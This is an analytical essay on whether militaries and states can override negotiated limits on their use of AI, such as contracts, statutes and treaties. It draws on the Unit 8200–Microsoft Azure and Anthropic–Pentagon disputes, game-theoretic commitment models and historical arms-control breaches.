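# Whether a military or state that controls advanced AI can override agreed limits on its use

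## What negotiated limits on AI are and five ways to override them

Armed forces, intelligence services and police increasingly use AI systems built by private companies, under restrictions. Suppliers rule out certain uses in their contracts, parliaments forbid others by law, defence ministries write rules for their own staff, and governments sign treaties with each other. These restrictions rest on agreement, and the bodies that accept them have weapons, secrecy and the authority of the state. It is an open question whether and how they can override an agreement that gets in their way.

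Israel's defence ministry provides an example. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit had been storing Palestinian phone calls there since 2022. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* relays the details: millions of recorded calls a day, software that transcribed and translated them, and intelligence sources who said that officers used the material to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft (2025) opened a review nine days after the story and confirmed that its standard terms of service prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to the unit. Lawfare cites Israeli press reports in which military officials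 said that they had backed up the data before they lost access. If all this is right, the customer ignored its contract for about three years, the supplier's leadership learned of it from a newspaper, and enforcement did little more than make the customer change providers.

### Technical and political terms

A model is a program that a developer produces by training, in which computers process huge amounts of text or other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. When a developer runs a model itself, it usually adds a safety stack, which is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring that catch harmful requests. A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with the model. Customers accept it by contract, and the software doesn't necessarily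 enforce it.

A usage policy can set limits that the software does not enforce. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, the model of the American developer Anthropic: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the real-time safeguard only records risk scores, and Anthropic cannot see them. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. Courthouse News reports that when an appeals judge asked why Anthropic did not build its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare into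 the model, the company's lawyer answered that this was not currently possible.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A coercive body is an armed force, an intelligence service or a police force, together with the officials who command it. Civilian control is the rule that elected or appointed civilians, answerable to law, decide how such a body uses force. A minister who gives an illegal order does not meet this rule, despite being a civilian.

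### Four kinds of limit, and who may change them

A negotiated limit is an agreed restriction on how an AI system is used. The narrowest kind is a contract. For example, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the two parties can change such terms, and the terms bind nobody else, so they do not carry over when a ministry signs with another supplier.

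Statutes reach further because they can cover a use no matter which system performs it. The European Union's AI Act forbids police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, except for a short list of purposes such as finding abduction victims. Police chiefs and interior ministers cannot change that rule without the Union's legislature.

Official policy differs from the other kinds of limit because the body it restricts often writes it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. It is a negotiated limit only in the loose sense that allies, legislators and suppliers rely on it as a commitment, and the department's leadership can replace it without asking them. Policy can also work against the other kinds of limit. In January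 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War) instructed his officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Such a clause, also worded "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy.

Treaties, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, bind states. That convention does not cover national defence. The parties to a treaty can amend it together, and a single state can usually withdraw after giving notice.

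In a lawful amendment, the people entitled to change a limit do so through the established procedure and without coercion. This happens often. Anthropic revises its general usage policy on its own authority, most visibly in its *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect that September. It also writes exceptions for particular governments. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. According to its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), when deciding on exceptions Anthropic considers, among other things, the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it is under.

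Outsiders cannot always see the results. That public page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example of an exception, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also permitted offensive cyber operations. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop every remaining restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. The company made those concessions in a negotiation it could still leave, so they were amendments to the limits rather than overrides.

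### Five routes of override

A military or state overrides a limit when it uses an AI system in a way the limit forbids, or removes the limit, without the free consent of those who agreed to it. It can do this in five ways, which differ in what they require of it and in how easily others can detect them.

**Secret breach.** The body breaks the limit without disclosing it. Unit 8200's alleged use of Azure is an example, and it shows how hard a breach is to establish even after the press has reported it. Microsoft's first internal review found nothing. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes this partly to the employees who knew most telling the least. A second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, found support for parts of the reporting, and Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation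 Follow Up* confirms that those findings did not change afterwards. But as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out, the investigators used only Microsoft's own business records and never looked at what the military had stored. Microsoft gave customer privacy as the reason. It therefore cut off a customer without having seen the central facts of the breach.

In **reinterpretation**, officials keep the wording of a limit but read it more loosely. For example, a ministry whose contract bars "mass surveillance" might buy the location records of several million people from data brokers and have a model search them. Its lawyers can argue that buying data that is openly for sale is not surveillance. An "all lawful purposes" clause leaves the limits entirely to such interpretations. During the negotiations, Anthropic objected that AI permits surveillance of Americans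 "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The effect of a law can depend on how one verb is interpreted. In 2026 two federal courts considered the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems and must stay out of them. The California court applied a statute that refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and found that Anthropic did not fit. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied a different statute that includes the words "otherwise manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court held that training a model not to perform certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought that this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department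 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). These judges interpreted a law on suppliers in public, with a dissent on the record, but officials interpreting a limit on their own use of AI may do so in a classified memorandum, with no opposing party.

**Removal under pressure** happens when the other party gives in to a threat and agrees to drop the limit from the text. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused, so this was only an attempted override.

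The line between hard bargaining and pressure is not obvious. Any large customer can threaten to buy elsewhere, and the California court took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. A workable test is whether the threat depends on powers that only a state has. An ordinary customer cannot forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. Three days later, Hegseth announced such a ban for every company that does business with the US military.

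In **substitution**, a body leaves the limit in place and moves the work to a system without one. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer its data to Amazon's cloud. Hegseth raised this option when he told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Substitution often breaks no promise, and it is the only one of the five routes that a body can take openly and with a clear conscience. It is still an override because the use that the parties ruled out goes ahead without the consent of the party that insisted on the limit. It works best against contracts, because changing the supplier does not avoid a statute or treaty that covers the use itself.

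**Open defiance or seizure.** A body may announce that it will ignore the limit, or take the model by force or by compulsory order. There is no clear example yet for a frontier AI model. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came nearest, since Hegseth presented it as a way to obtain Claude without the restrictions, but the Pentagon designated Anthropic instead. Whether defiance requires seizure depends on where the weights are. Microsoft could switch off Unit 8200 because the services ran in Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model afterwards. A ministry that already holds a model in this way can defy the limit by continuing to use it, without seizing anything.

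### Three conflicts that people confuse

Who the parties to the conflict are matters more than much of the public argument about military AI recognizes. That argument treats every override as the same kind of event, a government escaping limits on its use of AI.

A government has a serious argument for refusing limits set by a private developer. In heated terms, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide. Civilian control is about who commands armed force, and a software company is neither elected nor appointed to do so. When a civilian secretary, chosen by an elected president, refuses a supplier's conditions, he may be exercising civilian control properly. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor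 that can withhold or condition critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The government allowed six months to phase Claude out, which lends this point some weight. The D.C. Circuit was receptive as well. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that, at an early stage, the court weighed the financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic conceded the principle when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions.

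How far the argument applies depends on what the company asks for. A veto over particular operations would intrude on military command. A condition of sale, fixed in advance and known to both sides, is much closer to a manufacturer's refusal to certify an engine for a use it has not tested. The Pentagon alleged that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions, but the California court found no evidence of any demand beyond the usage policies. The official who made the allegation later traced it to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic said there that the department would have to call in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. This was the closest thing to a veto, but it was also an offer to be flexible about the restriction.

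Another weakness in the argument from elections is that a government's accountability to its own voters gives little protection to people who cannot vote. In the Israeli case, the unit reportedly stored the calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who have no vote in Israeli elections.

A coercive body, or the officials who command it, cannot appeal to civilian control when acting against their own legislature or courts, because civilian control exists to prevent such defiance. A clear example is an intelligence service that runs a model on citizens' messages in breach of a statute and hides this from the parliamentary committee that oversees it. A dispute with a company can become this kind of conflict. The California court held in August 2026 that the measures against Anthropic went beyond what Congress had authorised and were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The D.C.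 Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected the judges to grant it. There was an early sign that the government would obey the courts. After the California court issued a preliminary injunction in March, the government's central purchasing agency restored access to Claude within about a week, according to a summary for contractors on Mondaq. However, that agency is not an armed service, and it gave up little by complying.

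States have no common legislature, court or electorate to settle who was entitled to do what. A government that breaks a treaty on military AI may have the full support of its parliament and voters, so civilian control still works at home even though the other parties lose what they bargained for. The same act can also be part of more than one conflict. A defence minister who removes a supplier's ban on autonomous weapons from a contract may be acting within his rights toward the company but still be breaking a statute or a promise to an ally.

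## Why armed and security bodies keep or reject limits

A defence ministry can sign a limit on AI in good faith and break it two years later because it now has more to gain from breaking the limit than from keeping it. If the supplier, legislature or foreign government on the other side can foresee this, it has little reason to trust the promise even on the day of signing. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise to keep an agreement because it will later gain by breaking it. The theory, which comes mostly from the study of war and military coups, sets out what has to be true for armed parties to keep their word when nobody can force them to.

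### Promises without an enforcer

War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may fail to reach one. Governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal, even when each knows the other's strength and motives perfectly.

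His simplest example is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this problem by punishing broken promises later. That doesn't work here, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and can't punish anyone.

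A promise can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose that state A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today and will have a 70 per cent chance from next year on. A would like to promise B that it will not exploit this, but B knows that a stronger A will demand more. Fearon shows that B attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is what a war costs B, and δ is the discount factor, the value of a benefit next year as a share of the same benefit today. Take δ = 0.9, and let a war cost B two years' worth of everything in dispute. Attacking now is then worth 4 to B, while the best peace that A can credibly offer is worth 1.9. Neither side needs to be greedy or mistaken for this to happen.

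Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several such cases share one mechanism, in which agreements break down because power shifts too far in a single period. Peace preserves a surplus equal to everything there is to divide minus the total that the two sides could secure by fighting. If one side's position improves by more than this surplus from one period to the next, no promise it makes can compensate the other for waiting. When both sides are patient and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is a jump of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. A rise of 50 points spread evenly over ten periods would never cross it.

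The speed of AI progress may therefore matter more than its eventual extent for limits on military AI. Two rivals who expect their capabilities to grow gradually can adjust an agreement as they go. If one of them expects to be far ahead within a single period, the other has reason to doubt any restraint it offers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before either state achieves it. The post deduces this from the model and offers no evidence about how governments actually think. Fearon himself was cautious about the extreme case, in which the advantage of striking first makes every settlement pointless. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about that advantage, but he found none who reasoned this way. He thought it more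 plausible that such advantages reduce the number of workable deals and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

Sometimes the thing under negotiation is itself a source of power. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Delivering an AI model to a ministry can be a similar concession. The developer can withhold the model before delivery if it dislikes the terms, but afterwards, under an arrangement like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, it can withhold only the next version, which gives it leverage only as long as the ministry wants that version.

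### How quickly a breach has to come to light

Most parties to a limit survive a breach by another party and can respond to it, so repeated dealing can keep them all compliant, provided that they detect breaches soon enough. A standard repeated game shows how soon they must detect them.

Two parties have agreed on a limit, and in every period each either complies or breaches. While both comply, each receives R per period. A party that breaches undetected receives T per period, which is more than R. After k periods the other party discovers the breach and stops complying for good, after which the first party receives P per period. Each party discounts future payoffs by a factor of δ per period.

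Complying forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaching is worth T for the first k periods and P for all the rest, which adds up to

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ)

Compliance is at least as good as breach when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and therefore when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is the gain from breaching divided by the loss from discovery. The left-hand side shrinks as k grows, because a penalty matters less the later it comes.

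Suppose a state gets 3 per period if it complies (R), 5 while its breach is undiscovered (T) and 1 after discovery (P), and values each period at 0.9 times the one before (δ). These payoffs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Compliance is then worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for a breach discovered after six periods and 30.9 for one discovered after seven. Complying is therefore better only if the other side would discover a breach within six periods, which is a year and a half if a period is three months. Unit 8200's alleged breach of its contract with Microsoft lasted about twice that long before a newspaper reported it.

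The result is most sensitive to P. A party that trained its staff, collected its data or tested its weapons during the breach keeps those advantages after the agreement collapses. If these advantages raise P from 1 to 2, the longest tolerable delay in detection falls from six periods to three. At P = 3, the party is as well off after discovery as it was under the agreement, so it has no incentive to comply, however quickly a breach is detected.

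A belief that the other side is cheating has a similar effect. Suppose a party receives 0 if it complies while its rival cheats and 1 if both cheat, and that the rival's cheating would never be detected. If the party thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating, it will comply only if its own cheating would be detected within two periods. If it thinks the chance is two in three, it will not comply at all.

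| Change from the first example | Longest delay at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| None (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9) | 6 periods |
| Undetected breach pays more (T = 7) | 3 periods |
| The future counts for less (δ = 0.8) | 3 periods |
| Breach leaves a lasting lead (P = 2) | 3 periods |
| Even odds that the rival is cheating | 2 periods |
| Breach leaves a larger lead (P = 3) | Compliance never pays |

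A rival's assurances do not help much. Fearon shows that when a government loses nothing by announcing that it is willing to fight, the announcement has no effect, because a bluffing government would say the same. Declarations of compliance have the same weakness. They become informative only if they hurt a cheater more than an honest party, for example because they come with access for inspectors. Even good information does not always save an agreement. Powell points out that war became more likely as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, because it became increasingly clear that no concession Britain could accept would satisfy him.

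The game also assumes that the injured party responds to a breach. A supplier that depends on a ministry's money may discover a breach and keep supplying it anyway, in which case P is close to T. If a state has no comparable system of its own, withdrawing from a treaty hurts only itself.

### Obedience inside a state

Within a state, legislatures, courts and ministers are supposed to enforce limits on the armed forces, and they can punish disobedience in ways that no state can punish another. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats civilian leaders as a principal, who gives instructions, and the military as an agent, who carries them out but has its own preferences. In this account, the military's obedience depends on whether it expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

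In its simplest form, an armed body complies when

q × F > G

where q is the chance of detection, F the cost of the punishment and G the gain from disobeying. If disobedience gains an intelligence service 2 and the punishment would cost it 10, civilians need to detect more than one breach in five. If the realistic punishment is only 4, they need to detect more than half.

Disobedience in this theory includes acts much milder than mutiny. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which reviews Feaver's book, lists foot-dragging and leaks as forms of what agency theorists call shirking. It also explains that civilians often fail to look because monitoring requires money and attention, and the more it requires, the less intrusive it tends to be. A parliamentary committee with a few cleared staff, for example, will not read through millions of database queries.

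Punishment is uncertain too. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compared two cases in which they had little doubt that an American general was insubordinate. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell obstructed President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly, but Clinton left him in his post. The penalty that matters to a general or an agency head is the one politicians would dare to impose, which may be far lighter than the one the law allows.

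Feaver treats the civilian executive as the principal, so if a defence minister orders the military to use AI in breach of a statute, the officers who carry out the order count as obedient agents. To analyse that breach, the legislature and the courts have to be treated as the principal and the minister as the agent. The minister's gain may also differ from the state's. In one of Powell's models, the faction in power starts a war that is bad for the country as a whole, because fighting and winning improves the faction's chance of staying in office. He notes that a state with a single, undivided interest would not have fought. By the same logic, a government could override a limit on domestic surveillance, even one that serves the country well, if the surveillance helps it keep power.

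### The guardianship dilemma

A penalty deters only if someone can impose it. A force strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, or at least to refuse punishment. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country in which a rich elite uses the military, defined to include the secret police, to prevent democracy. It calls a powerful military a "double-edged sword" because it represses citizens more effectively, but the elite must then pay soldiers enough to keep them loyal or accept the risk of a coup. The risk of a coup remains after a transition to democracy, because soldiers expect the new government to cut the army back as soon as it can. The government can pay them today but cannot credibly promise to pay them later, so they may prefer a coup to waiting. A lasting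 foreign threat makes democracy safer in this model because soldiers know that the government will continue to need its army.

The same problem can arise when a state temporarily relaxes limits on AI. Suppose a legislature lets a security service use a model to search all private messages during a wave of terrorist attacks. The service expects the old limits to return, so it has reason to use the interval to make its new powers hard to remove. If it promises to give them up afterwards, the legislature has reason to doubt the promise.

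McMahon and Slantchev (2015) reply in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that the usual reasoning overlooks the fact that a general who seizes the state also inherits its enemies. In their model, he must defeat first the ruler's guard and then the outside threat, and he receives nothing if he loses to either. He stays loyal if the threat is large enough. With the values they use for their graphs, an army three times as strong as the ruler's guard stays loyal when the outside threat is at least twice as strong as the guard. If the army is four times as strong as the guard, the threat must be about 3.3 times as strong as the guard.

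In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat as well as the general does can always avoid a coup by choosing how much to give the army, though this sometimes leaves the country less well defended. Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who overestimates it builds up a stronger army than the real threat can keep loyal. McMahon and Slantchev point to studies that found fewer coups during wars and international crises, when the threat is hard to dispute. They acknowledge that those studies explain the pattern differently, and that disagreement about a threat is difficult to measure. ACCORD's *Agency Theory* summarises a similar, earlier argument from Michael Desch's 1999 book, that civilian control is weakest when the threat is lowest.

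This reply works for coups but not for most overrides. A general who takes over the government in wartime makes the war harder to win, while one who ignores a restriction on autonomous weapons may make it easier to win and doesn't have to govern afterwards. A serious foreign threat can therefore reduce the danger of a coup while increasing the temptation to break limits on AI. The finding about disagreement is more relevant, because security services usually know more about foreign AI programmes than the legislators who set their limits. A service that expects tighter control when the foreign threat shrinks has little reason to report that it has shrunk.

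Two of the model's assumptions also matter for AI. McMahon and Slantchev assume that military resources are equally useful against foreign enemies and against the government, though they concede that submarines and fighter jets are of little use in a coup. A system that reads the whole population's messages would be very useful in one. They also mention, but set aside, how hard it is for plotters to recruit other units without giving themselves away. This may become easier if AI takes over work that plotters now need people to do. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising. Rulers fear this possibility, but it protects everyone else.

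### Five conditions, and how AI affects them

Together, the models imply that an armed or security body is more likely to reject a limit when it would gain a lot by doing so, violations are discovered slowly, punishment is weak, it believes it is in an emergency, and it suspects its rival of cheating. AI could speed up or slow down discovery, but it probably makes the other four conditions more common.

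The argument that AI increases the gain from breaking a limit is fairly strong. No staff of human listeners could have processed the calls that Unit 8200 reportedly collected. An intelligence service lost little by accepting a ban on mass surveillance when it couldn't have processed the recordings anyway, but it loses a great deal now. It is less certain that a breach also gives a lasting lead. The violator keeps its data and experience after the breach is discovered, but P does not rise much if rivals can copy the new capability within months.

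Overseers outside the body that uses the model are likely to be slower to discover a breach of the limits. A general-purpose model can summarise supply reports and rank targets on the same computers, so a satellite photograph of the building cannot show which it is doing. On classified networks even the supplier may be unable to see how the model is used, as is the case for Anthropic with Claude Gov. For overseers with access to the systems, however, AI could shorten the delay, because software can log every query, which was never possible with human conversation. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expected earlier information technology to strengthen civilian monitoring in a similar way. They did not expect officers simply to obey as they lost autonomy, but to bargain tacitly with the president over how many resources to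 commit to a crisis. The usefulness of AI logs depends heavily on who holds them and whether the body under scrutiny can edit them.

Suppliers seem to have little power to punish a customer that breaks the limits, because the customer can move to a competitor or may already hold a working copy of the model. AI does not directly reduce legislatures' power over budgets and appointments, but it may do so indirectly if a military or security service becomes so dependent on one system that suspending it would leave the country exposed. The service would then know that legislators would hesitate to suspend the system.

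An emergency lowers the discount factor, δ. Officials who believe that the next year will decide a war, or a race for AI, give little weight to penalties that arrive in three years. In the numerical example, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the tolerable delay. The emergency doesn't have to be real as long as officials believe it is, and talk of a decisive race may convince them. In the extreme case, they are in the same situation as the gunslingers, where nobody expects to be around for the next round.

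AI may worsen suspicion of rivals more than any other condition, because a state has difficulty proving that it is not using a capability. It can show inspectors an empty missile silo, but it cannot easily show them that no copy of a model is running anywhere on its territory. Honest parties may therefore abandon a limit that both would have preferred to keep. Faster and more credible verification would shorten the delay and reduce the suspicion.

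### Norms and other motives

The explanations so far assume that armed bodies act on calculation, and many officers would not recognise themselves in that description. The older view, which Samuel Huntington made dominant in the United States, relies on professionalism. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *What Military Officers Need to Know About Civil-Military Relations* (2013) describes a bargain in which civilians leave officers autonomy in military affairs, and officers stay politically neutral and serve whichever civilians legitimately govern. It also cites Eliot Cohen's objection that practice has often violated this theory. Feaver objects, as the Ashbrook Center reports, that by many of Huntington's own indicators American civilians did not adopt Huntington's mechanism during the Cold War, yet the country prevailed.

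That is a reason to doubt Huntington's explanation, but it doesn't show that norms have no effect. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the armed services to the principal-agent framework. The repeated game can include norms too, and they make a large difference there. If officers find a breach distasteful enough to take 1 off its payoff in every period it lasts, the longest tolerable delay in the first example rises from six periods to ten. If the distaste takes off 2, a breach gains them nothing and they comply even if nobody would ever find out.

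A shared history can have a similar effect. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders and their commanders can credibly share power after winning a long war because they depended on each other throughout it. AI developers and defence ministries have worked together for only a few years, and they have spent some of that time in court.

Armed forces sometimes keep a limit because it already suits them. Commanders generally want weapons that do what they order, so a rule requiring human judgment over autonomous weapons may not hinder them in ordinary times. The payoff from breaking the rule (T) is then no higher than the payoff from keeping it (R), and years of compliance are weak evidence that they will still keep it once it becomes inconvenient.

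Professional norms do not always lead officers to uphold a limit, either. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that senior officers support the principle of civilian control but have thought little about how it works. An officer with strong but unexamined respect for civilian authority will probably resist a colleague who wants to deceive Congress, but will probably also carry out a minister's order to ignore a software company's usage policy. The officer may even think it improper to hesitate. If the order also breaks a statute, respect for civilian authority gives the officer reason both to obey and to refuse, because the minister and the legislature are both civilian.

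## Past limits that armed and security bodies broke, and some that held

Five historical cases allow a rough test of these conditions. Germany rearmed in secret after the First World War. The Japanese navy opposed two naval treaties, though Japan largely observed them until it renounced them. The Soviet Union built biological weapons despite a convention that banned them. The CIA kept a poison that the American president had ordered destroyed, although the US Army complied and destroyed its biological weapons. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications without the court orders that the law required.

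### The American biological weapons stocks

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, notes that he still allowed research on defence against foreign biological weapons.

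The Army complied slowly and left a written record. *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the Church Committee's record of Senate hearings held in September 1975, includes a Pentagon legal adviser's chronology. Within a month of Nixon's announcement renouncing biological weapons, the secretary of defense had assigned responsibility for each of the president's decisions. In January 1970 six laboratories at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland, received orders to list the biological agents and munitions they held. Nixon approved a detailed destruction plan that December, and in November 1972 the Army reported that it had destroyed the whole stockpile, at a cost of $15 million. Staff cut up the delivery devices with hacksaws and melted them. One engineer testified that the devices had been much easier to make than to get rid of. According to Senator Charles Mathias, the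 Army destroyed the agents several times over, and did much of this in public, to convince Americans and foreign governments that the renunciation was real.

The CIA had its own stockpile at Fort Detrick, including anthrax and smallpox, under a project for which only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance. None of this stock was on the inventory that the Army unit in charge of it submitted in January. In February 1970 Nathan Gordon, the CIA chemist who ran the project, drafted a memorandum proposing to move the stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore for up to $75,000 a year. This would have been substitution, since the new custodian would have been outside the department that Nixon had told to disarm. Gordon's superior, Sidney Gottlieb, rejected the proposal, and Gordon told Fort Detrick that the CIA was giving up its holdings.

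Some days later, by Gordon's account, someone at Fort Detrick telephoned and offered to return 5 grams of shellfish toxin before the Army destroyed it. Gordon accepted, as did his project officer and a consultant. They knew the toxin had taken years of costly work to isolate and thought the agency might want it one day, perhaps for suicide pills. They did not tell their superiors. Nearly 11 grams arrived, and nobody has fully explained the surplus. A CIA official told the committee that this was enough to kill at least 14,000 people if swallowed, and many more if used with the dart weapons found in the same storeroom.

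Gordon defended the decision by arguing that the order covered only military programmes, not the CIA's, and that the toxin was a chemical rather than a biological agent. The second argument had some basis, because the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the text of Nixon's 1969 order, let existing chemical weapons stay overseas. But a secret directive of 20 February 1970, addressed to the CIA's director among others, renounced toxins whether produced biologically or by chemical synthesis. Gordon never saw it, and testified that he would have acted differently if he had. Three technicians had decided the legal question themselves, and Gordon said it had not occurred to them to ask a lawyer.

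Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, passed the order on orally to trusted colleagues. He considered this "as good as writing it in letters of blood". When the committee's chairman, Frank Church, asked who had told him the toxins were gone, Helms answered that, in addition to everything else, he had read it in the newspapers.

The president's decision led to written inventories and deadlines in the Army, but only to a conversation in the CIA. Army staff complied where someone outside their own small group was going to check, but some seem to have helped the CIA keep its toxin where nobody was, so the hearings do not support the conclusion that the Army was simply more obedient. Witnesses disagreed about who first suggested that the CIA take its toxin back, and several said the idea came from the Army's own staff. The Army's inventory of 17 February listed just over 2 grams of toxin,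 while the cans later found at the CIA held nearly 11 grams and carried an inventory date of 18 February.

The toxin was discovered because a later director, William Colby, repeatedly asked his staff to report anything questionable. In April 1975 an officer outside the project mentioned the link with Fort Detrick, and in May a search found the toxin in a vault. Colby told the White House and Congress. The vault also held other poisons that the CIA had treated as exempt because it did not intend them as general weapons of war. Time's *INTELLIGENCE* reports that Helms called the episode "an aberration", while Church concluded that ambiguity was a persistent problem at the agency.

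### Breaches that political leaders ordered or tolerated

Gordon acted without his superiors' knowledge, but in the German, Soviet and NSA cases, people at or near the top of the government knew what was happening.

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 volunteers and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors worked inside Germany until January 1927 and found enough violations for the Allies to delay their withdrawal from Cologne in 1925. The German forces took some of their most sensitive work abroad, where the inspectors had no authority. German pilots trained at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s, tank crews later trained near Kazan, and a front company in the Netherlands designed submarines.

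The generals took much of the initiative, but Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, supported the arrangement with the Soviets, and later governments knew about at least part of it. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian described the cooperation, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, attacked it in parliament. The cabinet fell the next day. The Allied inspectors nevertheless left Germany about six weeks later, as already agreed, and the training in the Soviet Union continued until 1933. In 1931 a German court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky of betraying state secrets because his magazine had written about the secret air force. When Hitler openly announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, Britain protested, but in June it signed an agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, including submarines.

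Better detection would probably not have saved the Versailles limits, because the Allies already knew about many of the breaches and were no longer willing to bear the burden of enforcing the limits. Germany was about as well off after its breaches were discovered as before.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons. Its main weakness was detection, because it provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that developed weapons under the cover of civilian pharmaceutical work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government voiced suspicions in 1980, but outsiders could not settle the question, and some respected Western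 scientists found the official story plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia has still not opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

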